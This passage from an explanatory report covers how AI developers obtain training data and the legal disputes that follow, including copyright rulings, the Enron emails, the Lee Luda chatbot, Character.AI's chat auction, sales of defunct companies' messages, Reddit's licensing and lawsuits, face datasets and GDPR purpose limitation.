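Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Publishers Weekly reported that Meta had obtained at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books from pirate collections. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was transformative, but he took the flood of competing books much more seriously and rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm, and Chhabria wrote that authors with better evidence would often win. He also called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology.

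A Delaware judge had already rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence in February 2025. Ross had used material from Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, to train a competing tool for finding court opinions. Alsup considered that case different because Ross's tool searched for existing opinions and didn't write anything new. Ross appealed the Delaware ruling.

The argument has since moved to New York, where authors and news organizations are suing OpenAI. In an October 2026 brief supporting them, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, contends that training isn't transformative at all and that neither the Google Books ruling nor *Bartz* justifies it. It says the Supreme Court weakened such precedents in 2023, when it ruled against Andy Warhol's foundation for licensing a portrait made from a photograph. Magazines had used both the portrait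 and the photograph to illustrate articles about the musician Prince. Under that decision, sharing the original's purpose hurts a copier's fair use defense more than it did before. How the decision applies to a chatbot is less clear, because a chatbot can explain a novel to one person and write a competing novel for another.

### Did Google train on its own scans?

Writers and illustrators sued Google in California in 2023 over its AI training. In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the claims about ten models but let some other claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Gemini was not among the ten. Miller (2026) reported in *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* that Google told the judge it had acquired the plaintiffs' books and images legitimately. Google already holds licenses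 for much of the material on its services, and Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) described how these licenses could make it harder to group the authors' claims together.

The publishers Hachette and Cengage asked to join that case, according to NISO's *Cengage and Hachette File Motion to Join Class-Action Lawsuit Against Google* (2026). In July 2026 they filed their own suit in New York with the journal publisher Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow. They allege that Google trained early versions of Gemini on works it held for Google Books, Google Play Books (its e-book store) and Google Scholar (its academic search engine).

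Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs have their strongest evidence for Google's use of files from its Google Play store. Publishers had supplied those files so that Google could sell e-books. The plaintiffs quote internal documents that called using them "highly problematic for Google" and warned of possible fines in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These warnings don't mention the library scans, but other evidence could apply to both sources. Google's staff found that models trained only on public-domain books did worse on several benchmarks, and Gemini's lead engineer allegedly explained that "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess". This makes it plausible that Google used the scans but doesn't prove it.

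The publishers also argue that the 2015 ruling covers only search and snippets. The judges did approve only those uses, but that doesn't make training illegal. If the New York court follows Alsup, it will assess the training copies separately, and Alsup sided with the developer on training. He also noted that Google's scans, unlike Anthropic's pirated books, came from libraries that already held authorized copies. The publishers may do better with the Google Play files if they can show that their contracts ruled out other uses.

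Neither case had settled the matter by late October 2026. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reported in *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026) that the New York judge had reserved a decision on whether to send the new case to California. The older case was also ongoing, and PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) described a dispute over whether seven textbook authors could join it.

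### One volume of letters under two laws

Developers in the copyright cases want to show that training is very different from what the books were for. That difference can count against them under European data protection law, because the GDPR's compatibility test is harder to pass the further a new use is from the original purpose.

Copyright gives authors a market for their work, and a use with a new purpose is less likely to take away their customers. Data protection law, by contrast, lets people foresee how information about them will be used, and a new purpose is more likely to surprise them.

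In a hypothetical case, a New York publisher brings out a poet's letters in 1978, and the poet dies in 1990. Several of the letters describe her teenage nephew's breakdown and stay in a psychiatric hospital. He is now in his sixties and lives in Lyon. A library has the book scanned for a search index, and years later a developer copies the scan in California and trains a chatbot on it in Dublin. American copyright law applies to the copying in California, and the GDPR applies to the developer's work in Dublin.

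| New use of the letters | Fair use in the United States | Purpose limitation in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| An unauthorized e-book | Weak case, because it replaces sales of the book | Close to the original purpose, since people still read the letters as a book |
| A search index with snippets | Strong case after *Authors Guild v. Google* | Further away, since a stranger can now find the nephew by name |
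| Training a chatbot | Strong case under *Bartz* if the developer obtained its copy lawfully | Furthest away, since nobody in 1978 expected it |

The two laws do differ, but purpose alone doesn't decide a case under either. A filmmaker who adapts a novel does something new with it but still needs permission, and a transformative use can fall outside fair use if it does enough damage to the market for the original. Under the GDPR, a new purpose isn't automatically incompatible with the original one, and there are allowances for archives and research. The developer could also argue that its model learns how people write letters and almost nothing about the nephew. Filters that stop the chatbot from reciting the book would help the developer under both laws, since they protect the publisher's sales and make it less likely that a stranger will read about the nephew's illness.

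A poet's estate can license her letters for AI training without consulting the nephew whose health they discuss. The GDPR doesn't cover the poet because she is dead, but it protects her nephew and gives extra protection to information about his health.

Even if the letters were in the public domain, the nephew would have the same complaint. Harvard's team chose what to release using HathiTrust's database, which records copyright status but not whether the people in a book are alive. Old books are usually out of copyright, and the people in them have usually died. But reports that US federal employees write as part of their jobs have no US copyright even when new, and many of them name living people.

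## Email and private messages

Researchers' standard collection of private email also came from government records. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) investigated whether Enron traders had manipulated prices during California's power crisis. FERC obtained employees' mailboxes as evidence and put them on its website in March 2003 so that the public could see the basis for its findings. The release contained 1.5 million emails, according to *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (Berry, Browne and Signer, 2007).

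Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, bought a copy of the Enron emails and found parts of it damaged. According to a description kept by the Library of Congress, staff at the research institute SRI repaired it. They left out attachments and deleted some messages at employees' request. William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University then distributed the result. EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset* traces this version to a project called "A Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes", so AI researchers wanted the emails for an office assistant from the start.

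Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, had a narrower aim, which was to test software that files emails into folders. They removed folders that a computer had generated, many of them full of duplicates. The number of messages therefore depends on the version:

| Version of the Enron emails | Messages |
|---|---|
| FERC's release | about 1.5 million |
| The copy Klimt and Yang started with | 619,446 |
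| The same copy after their cleaning | 200,399 |
| Cohen's version | 517,431 |

The messages come from the mailboxes of about 150 people, mostly senior managers. Many more people sent email to them or received email from them. Stanford University distributes a map of who emailed whom, which contains 36,692 addresses.

In 2020 the research group EleutherAI added the Enron emails to the Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus for pretraining language models. The group wanted some email because the Pile's other 21 sources contained hardly any. The messages took up less than one gigabyte and made up about 0.14% of the training mix. Developers trained several open models, including GPT-J and Pythia, on the Pile.

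Removing personal details from the Enron emails took much longer than publishing them. EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* describes how EDRM, a legal technology group, withdrew two versions of the dataset because they still contained personal information. EDRM now offers a version without private, health and financial details, but people who downloaded the earlier versions can still use them.

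The standard sample of email came from one failed company, Enron. The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in 2018 that researchers used Enron's mail because it carried little legal risk, and so accepted the biases of a company under investigation for fraud. Some of the sample's peculiarities are easy to see. The longest thread that Klimt and Yang found has 1,124 nearly identical messages, all from the deleted items of Enron's chairman, Ken Lay, demanding that he give away the proceeds of his stock sales.

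An email-filing program trained only on Enron's emails could learn many patterns that don't hold in any other office. For a language model trained on the whole Pile, the effect is probably small and would be hard to separate from the effect of the web pages. Researchers have had few alternatives because companies still in business rarely publish their email. The best-known alternative, the Avocado collection, also comes from a company that closed.

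### Lee Luda

A South Korean startup, Scatter Lab, ran a relationship-advice app called Science of Love. A user uploaded a conversation from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and the app estimated how the other person felt from signs such as how quickly they replied. Scatter Lab also used the conversations to build Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which it released on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. About 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks.

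The company trained the chatbot's model on about 9.4 billion of the messages, from some 600,000 users, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database of replies. When someone wrote to Luda, the model picked the reply that fitted best, so Luda's answer could be a sentence that a real woman had once typed to her boyfriend.

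Users soon reported answers that contained people's names, addresses and bank details. Luda also made abusive remarks about Black and disabled people and said it hated lesbians. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021.

In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ruled that Scatter Lab had used people's data outside the purpose for which it was collected and without valid consent. The company had relied on its privacy policy, which mentioned "developing new services" and treated logging in as agreement, but the commission found that people seeking relationship advice could not have expected those words to cover a public chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent and had posted some messages on the code-sharing site GitHub.

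The commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000 at the time), or one won for every 91 messages. Its ruling about purpose has probably mattered more than the money, because such broad wording is still common. Even a clear consent screen would have missed some people, because every conversation involved at least two people and usually only one of them had installed the app.

### What Gmail trains

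Email providers hold far more mail than any researcher could buy. In 2015, Google introduced Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, and in 2018 it introduced Smart Compose, which finishes sentences as the user types. It trained both on users' messages. Smart Reply could only suggest phrases that many people had written, which kept it from passing one user's secrets to another. Smart Compose generates its own text, so Google had to test whether the model had memorized rare phrases.

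Smart Compose also reproduced gender assumptions from the emails used to train it. When a Google researcher typed a sentence about meeting an investor, it suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Google then stopped it from suggesting gendered pronouns.

These features involved only modest purpose drift, because Google used email to help people write email. Training Gemini, its general-purpose model, on the same messages would be a much bigger change. In November 2025, widely shared posts claimed that Google had switched on a Gmail setting that allowed this. The security company Malwarebytes repeated the claim and later corrected it. Google replied that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train Gemini.

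The setting controls what Google calls "smart features", and users had some reason to be confused by it. Software can summarize an email without being trained on it. Google can also use emails to train a small model for Gmail, or to train Gemini. Google's denial covered only training Gemini. A lawsuit filed the same month, *Thele v. Google*, was mainly about access, and alleged that Google had turned on Gemini in Gmail and in Google's chat and video services without users' consent.

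In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets the Gemini app consult a user's Gmail and photos. Google said it does not train "directly" on the inbox. It does train on limited information, such as users' prompts and Gemini's answers, after taking steps to filter out or obscure personal data. An answer that summarizes an email contains some of its content, which could end up in the training data if the filters miss it.

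### The Irish statement of December 2026

Several technology companies had plans that went further, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). The commission is Ireland's privacy regulator and leads supervision of the many technology companies with European headquarters there. It published the statement on December 4, after some weeks of talks with companies about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in other software for a user.

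An agent that can open someone's email and direct messages has access to some of their most private information, on a scale the commission called unprecedented. Several companies had intended to train models on data from private messages, obtained through people's use of an agent or similar tool. The commission told them that training on private communications seriously intrudes on users and non-users alike and "is not compliant with the GDPR". The companies clearly committed that it "will not now happen". The commission said it would work to ensure they kept these commitments and would take further regulatory action where necessary.

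The regulator treated health records and other special category data, which have extra legal protection, somewhat differently, saying that companies may not train on them "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several companies have committed not to use such data, and talks on this and other issues continue. The regulator also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training and encouraged them to read companies' policies. It will keep assessing training on personal data with other European regulators.

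This is the clearest position any regulator in these disputes has taken on private messages. The commission refers to data extracted through an agent, which seems to cover the agent's summary of an email as well as the email itself. But the statement is short and is not a formal decision with published legal reasoning. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* reports that the pledge applies to Europe and that the commission did not name the companies. Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether a particular company made the pledge or is keeping it.

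### The other correspondent

Suppose a woman emails her brother about her miscarriage. She pays for a small email provider because it promises not to analyze her mail. Her brother uses a free account with a large technology company and connects an AI agent to it so that he can find old travel bookings. He has accepted the company's terms and can change the settings, but his inbox also contains her email. She never accepted those terms and may not know the agent exists. The right to opt out is of little practical use to her, because she has no account with the company and no reason to look for its opt-out form.

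Choosing a different email provider protects people less than they might think. In 2014 the researcher Benjamin Mako Hill, who ran his own mail server, checked his archive and found that Google had about half of his personal email because so many of his correspondents used Gmail.

American courts have considered whether people who email a Gmail user consent to Google's use of their messages, in cases about advertising. Google used to scan emails to choose which advertisements to show. In 2013 it argued that people who email a Gmail user cannot be surprised that Google processes the message, just as people who write to a business colleague cannot be surprised when an assistant opens the letter. Judge Lucy Koh let the case continue and rejected the claim that merely emailing a Gmail user means agreeing to any use of one's words. Google later settled a separate case brought by a man who didn't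 use Gmail, and agreed to stop scanning messages for advertising before they reached the inbox.

Google's comparison of its email processing to an assistant opening letters works well for delivering mail and filtering spam. It works less well for training AI models, because most people don't expect an assistant to copy their letters into a textbook. Consent is also a problem when a message comes from someone who uses a different email service. If a woman emails her brother, he can't reasonably agree to training on her behalf. The company could train only on messages its own users wrote, but that would still include the brother's reply, which discusses her and probably quotes her email.

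### Character.AI's chats go to auction

A provider's promises also depend on whether it stays in business. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform and its users' conversations. In November, 42 attorneys general objected. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

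*Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the attorneys general's account that each chat was linked to the user's profile, that the data included risk scores for users the company had flagged, and that some people had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The Oregon attorney general's office complained that nothing required the buyer to protect the chats, as Duncan (2026) reported in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*. The only bidder whose name was public had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

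Character.AI told users that "we do not sell personal information", but the *Character.ai Privacy Policy* also allowed it to disclose information in a "sale of company assets". The two statements can be legally consistent. California's privacy law, for example, doesn't count handing over data in a bankruptcy as selling it, though a teenager confiding in a chatbot could hardly have been expected to know that.

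Bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a company promised customers not to transfer their personal information, it must either sell in line with that promise or get a judge's approval after an independent ombudsman examines the sale. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The buyer will receive adults' data but not minors' accounts or data. The attorneys general had asked for more than the exclusion of minors, which does not determine what the buyer may do with adults' chats, including whether it may train models on them.

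### The trade in dead companies' mail

The ombudsman rule protects people who gave their details as customers. It mostly does not cover employees' messages, which AI developers now want most.

Developers use workplace messages to train AI because public web pages contain few examples of ordinary office work. Cailian Press's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The support ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause in the chat program Slack, an email contains the solution, and the code archive shows what they changed. Together these records show an agent how people fixed the fault. Gizmodo explains that developers use such data to build "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces in which agents practice tasks during post-training.

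When the transcription company cielo24 closed, it sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and work tickets for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* (2026). SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, arranged the sale. Its data marketplace has hosted more than 150 deals since April, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder got about $25,000 for his startup's code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its documents and messages. Developers have released no tests showing whether such records train agents better than the alternatives.

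Brokers also approach companies that are still in business. Cailian Press reported that the data supplier Mercor offered the startup Warmly as much as $300,000 for internal records, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to a larger company. Warmly's chief executive refused. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes offers of $350,000 to $1.8 million.

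The largest known sale came from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the airline's data at a bankruptcy auction in August with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported that the deal included about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. Court records from August exclude 97.5 million passenger profiles from the sale, according to George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026). In November, however, *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) listed booking and frequent-flyer information as part of the deal. The court records are the better evidence, unless the terms changed after August.

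The flight attendants' union objected that the sale protected customers better than employees, although the employees' data was more confidential. Google answered that it would receive no personal information, because a third party would first de-identify the data by removing whatever pointed to particular people. *'Adding insult to injury'* (Hong, 2026) describes the union's concern about "referential integrity", which means that each person keeps the same label throughout the data. If a flight attendant becomes "Person 4182" in every message, the conversations still make sense, which is useful for training. But a reader who recognizes her from one message about a delayed flight can follow her through all the others. Members of Congress similarly warned, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Hoyle (2026), that someone could identify workers by combining messages with crew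 bases and employment histories.

The union won substantial changes to the sale without ever trying to stop it. According to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), Google agreed to exclude medical information, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also promised not to re-identify anyone and agreed to let an independent assessor, whom the union would help choose, review the de-identified data. The judge approved the sale on November 17.

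Employees of a startup that closes quietly usually lack what Spirit's flight attendants had, which was a union with lawyers and a public court case in which to object. Such employees had little say even while their employers were in business. In 2024, when Slack was training its own machine-learning models on customers' messages, a worker who objected had to ask the employer to opt out, as Engadget's *Slack has been using data from your chats* reported.

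## Posts, photos and profiles on social platforms

Unlike office workers whose Slack messages are sold, people who post on social platforms usually want others to read their posts, so few can complain that AI training exposed a secret. They more often object that a company is selling work they gave away, or that a post spread far beyond the few people they wrote it for.

### WebText

OpenAI built WebText, an influential training corpus, from links shared on Reddit and used it to train GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they tried Common Crawl but found serious quality problems, including unintelligible pages. Paying people to sort a full web crawl would have been far too expensive, so the researchers relied on judgments that Reddit's users had already made for free.

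To build WebText, OpenAI's researchers collected every link from Reddit to an outside page that had at least 3 karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They extracted the text from the pages behind these 45 million links. For the version they used, they left out links created after December 2017, removed duplicates, and dropped Wikipedia because its presence in other datasets could have complicated their tests. This left slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for an open copy called OpenWebText2, credits Reddit's "decentralized curation" and notes that OpenAI didn't disclose its exact cleaning rules.

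Three karma is a low threshold, since a new Reddit post starts with one point and needs only two more votes. Radford and colleagues took the score as a hint that people had found a link interesting, educational or just funny, which is different from finding it true. The voters also came from an unrepresentative group. In a 2016 Pew survey, about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men, and nearly as many were under 30.

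Suppose a man kept a blog about looking after his father, who had dementia. He never used Reddit, but a reader posted a link to the blog in a Reddit forum for carers, and two other people upvoted the link. That was enough to make the blog eligible for WebText. Purpose drift affected the votes as well as the blog, because the voters were trying to help other carers find it.

WebText contained the pages that Reddit users linked to, not their own discussions. OpenAI later expanded it to 19 billion tokens for GPT-3. The expanded version was less than 4% of the text OpenAI had assembled but 22% of what the model processed in training, so Reddit's voters had far more influence than the dataset's size suggests.

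### Reddit and Stack Overflow sell access

In April 2023 Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said that Reddit no longer wanted to give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. It began charging for heavy use of its API, the interface through which outside programs fetch posts. Thousands of Reddit communities closed for days in protest, though mainly because the prices would force popular apps for reading the site to shut down. In early 2024 Reddit told investors that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, most of them for two or three years. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Reddit's agreements let Google show Reddit content in search results and let Google and OpenAI use it in their AI tools.

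Under Reddit's user agreement, people keep the copyright in their posts but give the company a permanent license that it can pass on to others. Someone who joined in 2012 and read the whole agreement would have learned that other companies might republish their posts, but nothing about language models. Contributors get none of the license fees, though Reddit reserved some shares for moderators and active users to buy at the offering price when it went public in March 2024.

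Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had made a more specific promise. Since 2008 its contributors have published under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse an answer, even commercially, if they credit the author and share any adaptation on the same terms. The company also regularly released a copy of the whole archive, which many contributors saw as protection against a future owner restricting access to their work.

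Stack Overflow announced a deal with Google in February 2024 and one with OpenAI that May. Some users then deleted or defaced their best answers, and the site restored the answers and suspended accounts. The site had a reasonable case, since the license on users' posts is irrevocable and programmers may still need old answers. But the protesters had asked for very little in return for their work, mainly credit. OpenAI promised to credit Stack Overflow when ChatGPT displayed its content, but the promise doesn't cover what a model learns in pretraining.

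That July, Stack Overflow began asking people who downloaded the archive to agree not to train language models on it, because the company was now selling that content and wanted to stop others from taking it for free. Contributors objected that their license contains no such restriction.

It isn't clear how much more such archives will earn. In July 2026 Reddit reported second-quarter sales of $805 million, up 61%, but no new AI licensing deals, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Most of Reddit's revenue still comes from advertising.

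### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit has sued companies for taking its content without a license. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in San Francisco, alleging that the company had trained on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic said it disagreed and would defend itself vigorously. Reddit also hadn't asked each user before licensing their posts. Its stronger argument is that it requires licensees to respect deletions and other privacy rules, which a scraper can ignore.

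*Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the claims as breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass (by burdening Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. None is for copyright infringement, since the users own most of the copyrights. Anthropic argued that the case was really about copying, so federal copyright law overrode the state claims. A state claim survives that argument only if it depends on an element that copyright law doesn't cover.

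In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found extra elements in all five claims, including the restrictions in Reddit's user agreement and its privacy promises to users, and sent the case back to state court. As Rijo notes, the order decided only where the case would be heard, though parts of it read like findings against Anthropic. The order still matters to other developers because fair use is a defense to copyright claims but not to contract claims. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects that other plaintiffs may bring similar claims in state courts.

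Anthropic then made the same argument to the state judge, Harold Kahn. The two sides argued for nearly two hours in August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reports that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule.

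A second case concerns Reddit posts that appear in Google's search results. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York, names the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping companies, including SerpApi. Reddit alleges that SerpApi's tool gets past Google's bot defenses by imitating human visitors, and that Perplexity uses the tool to collect snippets for its answers. The case therefore concerns retrieving text to answer questions rather than pretraining.

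The New York judge let Reddit's main claims proceed under a law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, as Loeb & Loeb explain, but dismissed its claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition as copyright claims in substance. Thompson had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about claims with the same names, which suggests that Reddit's promises to its users may be its best protection against the argument that such claims are really about copyright.

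Critics think Reddit should not be suing at all. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. The judge, however, said that Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts itself and that the law allows any injured person to sue. The users who wrote posts are not parties to either case, and any damages would go to Reddit.

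### What Meta, X and LinkedIn take

A platform that trains its own models needs neither a scraper nor a buyer. Meta, X and LinkedIn describe their practices in help pages and policies:

| Company | What it uses for training | What it says it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions; conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI | Private messages, unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta AI; accounts belonging to under-18s |
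| X | Public posts; conversations with its chatbot, Grok | Posts from accounts that the user has made private |
| LinkedIn | Profile details such as jobs, education and skills; public posts and comments; saved résumés | Private messages, passwords, payment details and individual salary data |

The rules also depend on where the user lives. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) describes how LinkedIn, which had already started training elsewhere, extended it to the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong in 2025, with an opt-out. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. X rewrote its terms to cover AI training and lets users opt out in their settings.

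Companies can also reuse data from AI tools in other products. Naidu reports that since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI tools to personalize advertisements, with no opt-out for Americans. The change doesn't apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

Most of the exclusions depend on the settings of whoever posted the material. Suppose the coach of an under-12 soccer team posts a match photo on a public Facebook page and names the goalscorers in the caption. None of the children has an account, so Meta's exclusion of children's accounts doesn't protect them. Their parents can't make the page private because the coach controls it. Meta acknowledges that it may process information about people who have never used its services if they appear in someone else's photo or caption.

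Meta's privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, confirmed to an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that Meta didn't train on accounts belonging to under-18s but did use pictures of children that adults had posted publicly. She also agreed that Meta had been collecting adults' posts going back to 2007, unless they had made them private.

### Flickr faces in MegaFace and IBM's dataset

Researchers were reusing family photographs long before chatbots became popular. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released a list of about 100 million pictures and videos that users had shared under Creative Commons licenses. Researchers at the University of Washington used the list to create MegaFace, a collection for testing and training face recognition software. Its training set held 4.7 million faces of about 672,000 people.

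Face recognition software needs several pictures of each person to learn from, but the Flickr photos came without reliable names. The researchers therefore grouped similar faces within each account's photos, assuming that they showed the same person. Family albums suited this method well because parents photograph the same children repeatedly.

In 2019, Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik of The New York Times traced some of the Flickr photos in MegaFace, a University of Washington face recognition dataset, to a mother who had uploaded pictures of her children around 2005 and forgotten about the account. Companies that built surveillance tools had used the dataset. Yahoo, which owned Flickr when it released the photos for research, had distributed links instead of image files so that users could still withdraw their pictures. MegaFace distributed copies, so withdrawing a picture from Flickr no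 longer removed it from the dataset. The university stopped offering MegaFace in 2020.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million Flickr images with labels for features such as skin tone and the distances between parts of the face. IBM wanted to help developers make face analysis systems fairer, because such systems, including its own, had made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Olivia Solon of NBC News found a photographer with more than 700 pictures in the dataset, who said the people in them didn't know they were included. IBM offered to remove photos on request, but it hadn't published a list of the photos, so most people couldn't tell whether they were in the dataset.

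The photographers had used licenses that permit copying, many of which also allow commercial use. But a photographer usually owns only the copyright, and can't give away the privacy of the person photographed. The current Creative Commons licenses don't license privacy rights. The photographer waives their own as far as the license requires, but the waiver doesn't bind anyone else in the picture. The head of Creative Commons similarly argued in 2019 that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy.

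An Illinois law instead requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, whoever owns the photo. Illinois residents sued IBM in 2020, and a judge let most of the case go ahead. They also sued Amazon and Microsoft, which had downloaded IBM's dataset, but lost in 2022 because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

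The dating site OkCupid promised in its privacy policy to share users' personal information only with service providers, business partners and related companies, or after telling users and letting them opt out. In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that OkCupid had nevertheless given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data, without a contract limiting what the company could do with the data.

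The FTC's announcement didn't name the company, but the legal blog Inside Privacy identifies it from the complaint as Clarifai, an AI developer. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) describes how Clarifai got the photos. In 2014 its founder, Matthew Zeiler, told an OkCupid co-founder by email that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai, which used the photos to train face recognition models.

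The New York Times revealed the transfer in 2019, and the FTC alleges that OkCupid then told users and the press that it wasn't involved with Clarifai. Under the settlement, OkCupid and its affiliate Match must not misrepresent how they handle personal data. They paid no fine because the FTC cannot impose one for these violations.

Clarifai told the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use. The FTC went further in its earlier case against the photo app Everalbum, proposing an order that required the company to delete models it had built from users' photos, as the World Privacy Forum noted.

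The FTC's case against OkCupid depended on the company having broken a promise in its policy. If the policy had openly allowed sharing photos with AI developers, the FTC would have found it much harder to call the transfer deceptive, even though users looking for a date would have been no more likely to expect it.

### Deleted posts and small audiences

Unlike most web pages, social platforms let people delete what they've written, and people rely on this. The judge in Reddit's New York case accepted that being able to delete a post helps people speak candidly about subjects such as fertility and addiction. But scrapers may keep their copies of a deleted post, just as developers keep Common Crawl's old files, and other pages may quote it. Radford and colleagues printed examples of WebText's contents, including a passage that quotes a Canadian election candidate's "now-deleted post". The same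 thing can happen to anyone's post, though voters may have good reason to remember what a politician wrote.

People can still be identified from social media data after their names are removed. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a guide for researchers who use such data, explains that a person's connections, communities and commenting habits can identify them. Someone who posts in forums for a small town, a rare disease and a particular make of motorcycle may be the only person who posts in all three. Under the GDPR, such posts remain personal data even though anyone can read them.

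A public post may also have had almost no audience. In 2024 Human Rights Watch checked a tiny fraction of LAION-5B and found 190 photos of Australian children. One was a still from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their final exams. The video's owner had set it to "unlisted", so it didn't appear in YouTube's search results, but anyone with the link could watch it.

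## The legal test for using personal data for a new purpose

Companies rarely collect customer data to train models. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, give the examples of purchase histories and loyalty program records, which companies often want to reuse for training. Under the GDPR, a company that does this must pass two tests, and passing one does not guarantee passing the other. The new purpose must be compatible with the original one, and the company must have a legal ground for the training.

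### The five factors

The purpose limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(b), rules out only incompatible purposes. Article 6(4) lists five factors that the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data, must consider:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the controller and the people concerned
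- the nature of the data, especially whether it includes special category data or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for those people
- appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymization (replacing names with codes)

The factors have no fixed weights, and the controller may consider others. It makes the first assessment itself, though a regulator or court may later disagree. It can skip the assessment if people consent to the new purpose, or if legislation authorizes that purpose to protect certain public interests, such as national security.

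### A photo site from 2012

Suppose a photo-sharing site opened in Lisbon in 2012 and told its members that it would store their pictures and show them to anyone they chose. It now wants to train a model that generates images from written descriptions, using every picture and caption on the site. One member, Inês, has a public album of wedding photos, including one captioned "Marta dancing, six weeks after her operation." Marta is Inês's sister and has never had an account.

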